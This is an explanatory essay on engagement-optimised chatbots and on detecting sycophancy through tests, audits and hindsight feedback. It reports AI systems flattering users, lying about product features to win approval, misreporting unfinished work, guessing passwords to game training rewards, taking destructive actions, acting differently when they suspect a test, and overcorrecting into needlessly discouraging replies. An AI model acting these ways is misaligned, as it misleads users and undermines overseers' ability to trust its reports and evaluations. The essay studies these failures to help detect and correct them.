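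### A chatbot selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where millions of people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) aimed to make the app's chatbots more engaging, and described engagement as the critical property for such chatbots.

The researchers began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. They then trained small reward models on users' behaviour and used them to select the highest-scoring of four candidate replies (best-of-N sampling). One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and a third whether both would happen.

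The researchers gave each version, and one with no reward model, to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the version without a reward model.

| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No request for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
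| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. The version that avoided replies users rejected hardly lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, but the further gain from combining both signals is less certain. It is unclear why retention differed, because all three versions reduced requests for another reply by about the same amount.

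This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between long sessions and worthwhile ones. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict in the logs of Zo, an earlier social chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer of them, and the 10% with the most conversations had shorter ones. These are only correlations, whereas Irvine and colleagues assigned users to different versions.

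Friction signals also did better than praise when Irvine and colleagues used star ratings. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted whether it would get all four lengthened them by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Since 84% of rated replies got four stars, the top rating did little to distinguish exceptional replies, and low ratings were more informative.

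None of these results shows whether users were better off. Retention is a sensible aim for entertainment, and there is no harm in returning to a good novel every evening. But a user who returns every day because a chatbot has replaced their real friends would also count as a success. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure loneliness, regret or dependence. They also didn't check what the preferred replies said, so we can't tell whether flattery contributed to the gains.

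Chai's labels counted the last reply in a conversation as a failure, even if the user had just gone to bed. A model trained harder on those labels might learn to make leaving difficult, whereas heart reactions at Meta encouraged early goodbyes.

### Where assistants differ from feeds

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist. When Facebook changed its ranking, publishers and political parties needed time to adapt, and some complained. A chat model writes its own material, so a single training run can change what gets written as well as what gets shown. The model can also write something that only one person will see. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's choices with a chronological feed, but an assistant has no equivalent unoptimised answer to compare against.

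Unlike a feed, an assistant often has a task that can fail. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty program may leave its user with an error message. Such failures give companies a check on engagement that feeds never had, as long as users notice them and the company counts them. The check is weakest in personal advice and companionship, the uses most like a feed.

A conversation can also end because the user got what they needed. At Google, developers' conversations with a coding assistant were longest when their messages were negative, so rewarding length there would partly have rewarded failure. Subscription assistants have a different commercial incentive from Facebook's. Facebook earned nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so more time on the site usually meant more money. A subscriber who gets a good answer in one message pays the same as one who needs ten, and costs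 less to serve. The incentive to answer in fewer messages weakens if an assistant depends on advertising, or if its managers treat daily use as the goal in itself.

Return visits seem to be a better measure than session length, and rejected replies seem more informative than continued conversations. Neither measure can replace checking whether the answers were good. YouTube reached a similar conclusion about news after trying clicks, viewing time and surveys.

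### Laws on engagement-driven chatbots

The main laws in force in the United States and the European Union by late 2026 restrict particular practices but don't prohibit companies from optimising chatbots for engagement. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That could cover an extreme case of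 training for engagement, but probably not a chatbot that is merely flattering or hard to stop using. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed going further, by banning the design of humanlike chatbots to make users dependent on them.

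## Detecting and correcting the drift

The law mostly leaves companies free to train on user approval, so they have to detect for themselves when approval diverges from quality. Sycophancy tests can catch the cruder cases before launch. After launch, a company also has to check some of the model's work directly.

### How the tests work

Most sycophancy tests change something about a question that shouldn't affect the answer, then measure how much the answer changes. Two such tests could use the calendar user's mistaken belief that 2100 is a leap year. In a false-premise test, the question contains the mistake, such as "What day of the week is 29 February 2100?" The model passes if it replies that there is no such date. In a pushback test, the tester asks whether 2100 will be a leap year, waits for the correct answer and then objects to it. The score is the share of correct answers that the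 model abandons.

An authorship test shows the model the same poem or business plan several times. The user says nothing about it in one version, claims to have written it in another, and says they dislike it in a third. The score is how much more positive or negative the feedback becomes. Tests of moral validation use quarrels, which have no answer key, so researchers use outside readers' verdicts or present both sides in turn, as ELEPHANT does.

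A model can pass an authorship test by praising everyone's work equally, because the test measures only differences. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) evaluates excessive praise in its own right. A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another, as Gemini's opposite rankings showed. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) therefore treats yielding as dependent on the task, the model and the kind of pressure.

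Most of these tests are also short and anonymous. Anonymous tests can miss targeted behaviour like that of Williams and colleagues' therapy model, and a test with only one objection can't show how a model behaves after ten.

### Scores in late 2026

Anthropic tests each new Claude model with an automated audit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the setting and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". It separately scores extreme cases, in which the tested model encourages a user's break with reality.

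By this measure, Claude has become less sycophantic. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. It then found a marked improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 has the best audit results of any model so far, but the audit covers so many behaviours that this is weak evidence about flattery in particular.

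The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge rates even a conversation about personal finance for sycophancy, propaganda and sexual content, so the averages depend on the mix of scenarios and don't measure how often real users encounter flattery. Anthropic also lists blind spots, including very long interactions and languages other than English. The judge is also a Claude model. Even if it doesn't favour other Claude models, it will miss a certain amount of praise in their responses if it has learned to treat that much as ordinary politeness.

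A separate test, MASK, first elicits what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or system prompt pressures it to. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than other recent Claude models. Most of the decline came from system prompts with requests such as writing an article that claims the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the claim was false but judged the request harmless. So the same model flatters users less but defers more to the businesses that write its instructions, at least on low-stakes falsehoods. A single honesty score would have hidden one of these changes.

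Definitions matter just as much for reports about finished work. In training, Anthropic's classifier flagged Mythos 5.1 for contradicting its own actions in 0.18% of episodes, on tasks that several models shared. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports in 59% of Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews. The models differ, but most of the gap must come from what was counted. Anthropic counted only clear-cut contradictions, as a share of all episodes, whereas Smyth and colleagues included omissions and looked only at jobs the agent hadn't finished.

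Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret, because a developer's test scenarios may suit its own models. In November 2025, the Claude 4.5 models did better on sycophancy than all the other frontier models tested with Petri, an audit tool from Claude's developer, Anthropic. But Anthropic has released Petri openly, so rivals can rerun it or change the scenarios.

#### Models that recognise a test

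A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong forum user "cheema" objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest version, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

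In a simulated conversation covering many months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked to a user who had come to depend on it heavily. The model declined to make the user's major decisions and kept steering them back towards other people and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a grader, yet the readout of its internal activity included the phrase "reward-model scoring example". The good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse with a real user. The natural next step would be to check whether such behaviour changes when researchers suppress the signs of a test.

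### Comparing friction with verified success

A more direct check is for the company to draw a random sample of real tasks after each release, whether or not anyone complained, and have people or automatic tests establish which ones succeeded. It then plots the friction rate against the verified failure rate. If the assistant is improving, the two should fall together. If friction falls faster than failure, users are noticing or reporting a smaller share of the failures.

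Here are three invented releases.

| Release | Tasks that failed | Tasks with a complaint about a failure | Share of failures that drew a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4.0% | 20% |
| B | 16% | 3.2% | 20% |
| C | 17% | 2.0% | 12% |

Release B is a real improvement. Release C drew fewer complaints than B but fails slightly more often. If users had been as quick to complain as before, C's complaint rate would have been 3.4% instead of 2.0%, and that difference is a warning sign of drift.

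The sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 audited tasks per release, the fall from 20% to 12% in the last column is a little over twice its standard error, so it would be just about distinguishable from chance. To reliably detect a rise in the failure rate itself from 20% to 22%, the company would need about 6,500 tasks per release. If each task takes an expert 20 minutes, even the smaller audit would take over 300 hours. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would have to audit weekly or monthly rather than at every release.

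The auditors shouldn't know which release produced a task or whether the user complained. They should also hold the mix of tasks constant, since a shift from fiction to programming would raise the complaint share even if the model hadn't changed. Most importantly, the company has to keep the audit results out of the reward. Once a model trains on the auditors' verdicts, they become another proxy, and the model can learn to fool auditors as Wen and colleagues' models learned to fool readers.

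Friction can also rise while the work stays the same, and this is not always bad. An agent that starts admitting its failures will draw more complaints about them, so the company would need to look at how the complaints arose before treating the increase as a fault.

Advice on a break-up has no verified outcome, so this check works best for code, calculations, bookings and factual research. For personal advice, the closest substitute may be to have people submit plans they know are bad, as the user with the soggy cereal cafe did, and measure how often the assistant praises the plans.

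### Feedback after the outcome

If users approve of bad answers because they can't foresee the consequences, one remedy is to ask them to rate the answers after they have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated consequences, which avoids both the wait and the harm of letting people act on bad advice.

The researchers distinguish two estimates of an answer's value. The foresight value is the user's estimate at the end of the conversation, when they can judge only by expectations the assistant has just shaped. The hindsight value is what the user's choice turns out to be worth, given facts that don't depend on what the assistant said.

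Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. On the researchers' scale, a suitable purchase at the lowest available price is worth 1, a purchase that doesn't meet the requirement is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely says that one model is 8K, the shopper expects a value of 1 and buys it. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. The lie therefore scores one point higher than the truth in immediate feedback, but one point lower in hindsight, once the shopper learns the television isn't 8K.

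Another model can simulate the outcomes, and the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly treated the television as 8K in one case out of ten, the lie would still score −0.8 on average. The simulator doesn't take its facts from the conversation, so the assistant can't make them more favourable and can raise its score only by changing what the shopper buys.

#### The simulated shoppers

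Liang and colleagues simulated a shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. Each had ten categories, and every conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the details, while the user had to ask. The assistants were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama played the users, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting and used them to train the assistants with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

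Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction, while the true value of the shoppers' decisions fell, eventually below zero, meaning the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked and to play down their faults. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together. The other two settings gave similar results.

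#### The test with people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with assistants trained in each way. Each participant had a requirement that the product had to meet, could ask about the feature and the price, and rated the service right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

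| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little an ordinary satisfaction score can reveal. One assistant left its users worse off than if they had stayed at home, yet its rating was about the same as the other's. An A/B test would need more than 6,000 ratings of each assistant to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, and if that difference is real, the test would favour the worse assistant. The rating correlated significantly with the value of the decision among users of the other assistant, but not among users of the one trained on immediate feedback.

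These effects are large, but shopping for a television suits the method unusually well because the requirement is explicit, the relevant fact is simple, and the user finds out the truth in a single step. The participants also chose from fixed questions and read replies the researchers had generated beforehand. Those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so if an assistant had put them off a good product, the second rating couldn't reflect the loss. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk users out of their plans in a similar way.

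It is also unclear how much training on hindsight reduces sycophancy. Liang and colleagues ran their shopping assistants on a general test of trustworthiness. On its sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. Hindsight training improved the score, but only very slightly. The score for avoiding invented facts, where higher is better, improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50. Hindsight training seems to have taught the model more about describing things accurately than about disagreeing.

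To simulate what follows a quarrel with a partner, a model would have to predict how the partner will react, and a model inclined to take the user's side may predict that the partner will end up agreeing with the user. The researchers accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. Delayed ratings from real users avoid the simulator's biases, but they take weeks to arrive, and many users won't give them. They would also miss slow harms like the one Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

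The method looks most useful where outcomes are definite and arrive soon after the rating, as with purchases, bookings and code that has to run next month.

### A quality threshold

Companies usually add their rewards together, which lets approval make up for poor quality. The alternative is to count approval only once an answer is good enough. If q is a quality score, a the predicted approval and τ the threshold, then

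reward = q if q < τ, and q + a otherwise.

Take three replies to someone with a flawed business plan, and set τ at 0.8.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw bluntly | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Names the flaw kindly | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Praises the plan | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

The kind reply wins under both rules. But under the sum, praise scores higher than the blunt reply, so a model that rarely produces the kind reply may drift towards flattery first. The sum can also pick a different winner if the weights change. If the company doubled the weight on approval, praise would win with 2.30 to the kind reply's 2.05. With the threshold, that praise can't win at any weight on approval, and the company can still use user feedback for what it does well, choosing the more welcome of two sound answers.

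Han and colleagues suggested something like this for Meta's heart reactions, but it remains a suggestion. The method depends on an accurate quality score. If the scorer mistakenly gave the flattering reply 0.82, the reply would receive its full approval reward and score highest, at 1.77. Training would then push the model toward the errors that the scorer misses. The filter in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment failed in a related way. The threshold also doesn't help when no answer passes, so on a task that the assistant always fails, the approval reward can't teach it to tell the user about the failure well.

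Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty has a similar weakness, because somebody has to detect that the user's belief is false. In both cases the developer needs a judgement of quality that doesn't come from the user. A developer that has such a judgement for only some tasks could count user approval on those tasks and ignore it on the rest.

### The state of the person rating

A rating also depends on the mood and circumstances of whoever gives it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that paid annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no direct evidence that this has happened. Reports of low pay, high workloads and disturbing material come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the extent to which the same people also compare chat answers isn't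 public.

Their arithmetic shows why a small effect could still matter. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.12. Training at β = 10, in Shapira and colleagues' notation, then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

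Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift. It may not improve the estimate much either, because people who work for the same contractor share the same conditions. In clusters of 200 raters with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, each cluster provides as much information as fewer than ten independent raters, so a workforce of 1,000 provides as much as about 48. Checking whether raters agree with one another won't reveal the shift, since tired raters may still agree.

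Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to look for traces of the bias in finished models. An auditor would assemble 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, about loneliness, about neutral facts and about the borderline between support and refusal, and collect at least five replies to each. A classifier would count the sentences that validate the user (V) and those that redirect them towards coping strategies, resources or solutions (R), and compute

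(V + 1) / (R + 1).

A reply with four validating sentences and one suggestion scores 2.5, and one with two of each scores 1. If a company had simply trained its model to be warm, the researchers would expect warmth to rise on all kinds of prompts. If strained raters had shaped the model, it should be unusually validating when the user is in distress, but no more validating than usual when asked for a fact.

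They plan to try these measures on three stages of Tülu 3 and have not reported results. They point out that a positive result wouldn't identify the cause, since a company may have deliberately made its model gentle with grieving people. GPT-4o also wrote some of Tülu 3's training answers and judged its preference comparisons, so any excess validation could have come from GPT-4o. To show that strain was responsible, researchers would need raters' work histories or an experiment on the raters.

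The idea may be more useful, though, for a company that trains on users' reactions than for one that trains on annotators' ratings. Users in distress rate their own conversations when they most welcome validation. The company could check whether the same people rate similar answers differently on good and bad days, and give less weight to approval from conversations in which someone is plainly desperate. But it would then have to infer and record its users' emotional states, which many users would presumably resent.

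### Complaints as leads

A company can also use friction signals to find failures without rewarding the model when those signals are absent. A detector flags a conversation, a person or a test establishes what went wrong, and only the verified result goes into training. In the calendar example, a reviewer would see the user's objection, look up the leap-year rule, and find that the assistant was right. The company could then add the exchange to its pushback tests.

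A detector's errors do less harm when it selects cases for review than when it supplies a reward. Liu and colleagues' detector was wrong about 39% of the messages it flagged. That would be a serious flaw in a reward, but in a review queue it means reviewers waste about two-fifths of their time. The assistant also gains nothing directly by making users less likely to complain, because the absence of complaints isn't rewarded. Failures that users don't complain about never reach the queue, so the company still needs its random sample.

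Anthropic already does something similar when it audits its agents' behaviour. Some of the scenarios continue real internal sessions in which a model had taken destructive or reckless actions. Anthropic uses these scenarios sparingly, to avoid tuning the audit to particular incidents and because a conversation recorded with one model is unnatural input for the next model.

The same approach worked on Anthropic's training data. While training Mythos 5.1, staff read some of the records and noticed that certain computer tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. A full review found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged cheating or allowed it. Anthropic removed these from future training until it could improve them. If it had only penalised the guesses it caught, the faulty tasks would have kept rewarding the ones it missed.

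Checking is slow, and a million unverified ratings seem to offer more information than any single verified case. But Peng and colleagues showed with their corrected labels that a few hundred careful judgements can help a lot if they concern an error that users make repeatedly.

### Stated rules and measured behaviour

Developers have published rules against flattery. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed the assistant not to change its position just to agree with the user, and to give constructive criticism rather than praise. About ten weeks later, it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rule was clear enough, but OpenAI wasn't measuring whether the model followed it.

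In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. On that view, a user who asks for blunt criticism should get it even if they have rewarded praise in the past. Many people who show an assistant their novel don't say whether they want criticism or praise, so the model has to use its judgement. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

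Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson. Claude should also behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

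A company can sincerely pursue these aims and still miss them. *From Constitutions to Control* found that preferences based on Claude's principles still favoured agreement. Likewise, instructing Mythos 5.2 to behave consistently under test is no evidence that it does. Published rules are still useful because they give outsiders a standard to test against. Showing that a model breaks its developer's rule on flattery is much easier than agreeing on how much flattery is too much.

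### Overcorrection

A developer can reduce sycophancy by making a model colder or more stubborn, and most sycophancy scores would count that as progress. Anthropic's audit checks for this with a "wet blanket" score for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more of a wet blanket. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5 but less warm, less fun and more discouraging.

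Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can be both candid and warm, and two releases are not enough to prove that candour has to reduce warmth. Still, it may be easier to train a model to give less encouragement in general than to train it to distinguish earned praise from unearned.

Correcting sycophancy can also make a model stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. Suppose a model gives way 60% of the time when users wrongly object to its answer, and 90% of the time when they are right to object. Training against agreement lowers these rates to 10% and 35%. A test that challenged only correct answers would show a large improvement. But the model now rejects 65% of valid objections, up from 10%, and the difference between the two rates, which measures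 how well it tells good objections from bad ones, has shrunk from 30 points to 25.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises a related doubt, since a user's objection is evidence and should affect the assistant's confidence. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right falls to 60%. The assistant should keep its answer, but check it again and sound less certain. If the user is an expert who objects to just as many wrong answers but only 2% of right ones, the probability falls to 23%, and the assistant should probably give way. A test that treats every change of answer as sycophancy would penalize the assistant for reasoning correctly.

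Better tests would include both justified and unjustified objections, and users with different levels of expertise. They would also include work that deserves praise, so that a model can't pass by withholding praise from everyone.

Users' objections to a colder assistant are harder to interpret. When people protested that GPT-5 felt cold, some presumably missed being flattered, while others had a fair complaint about its manner. The friction rate can't separate the two, but a company could do so by showing users one of three replies at random: one that makes a criticism warmly, one that makes the same criticism flatly, and one that leaves it out. If users are happy with the warm criticism, the complaint was about tone, and the company can fix it without withholding criticism. If only the uncritical reply satisfies them, the company would have to choose between their approval and the quality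 of its advice.
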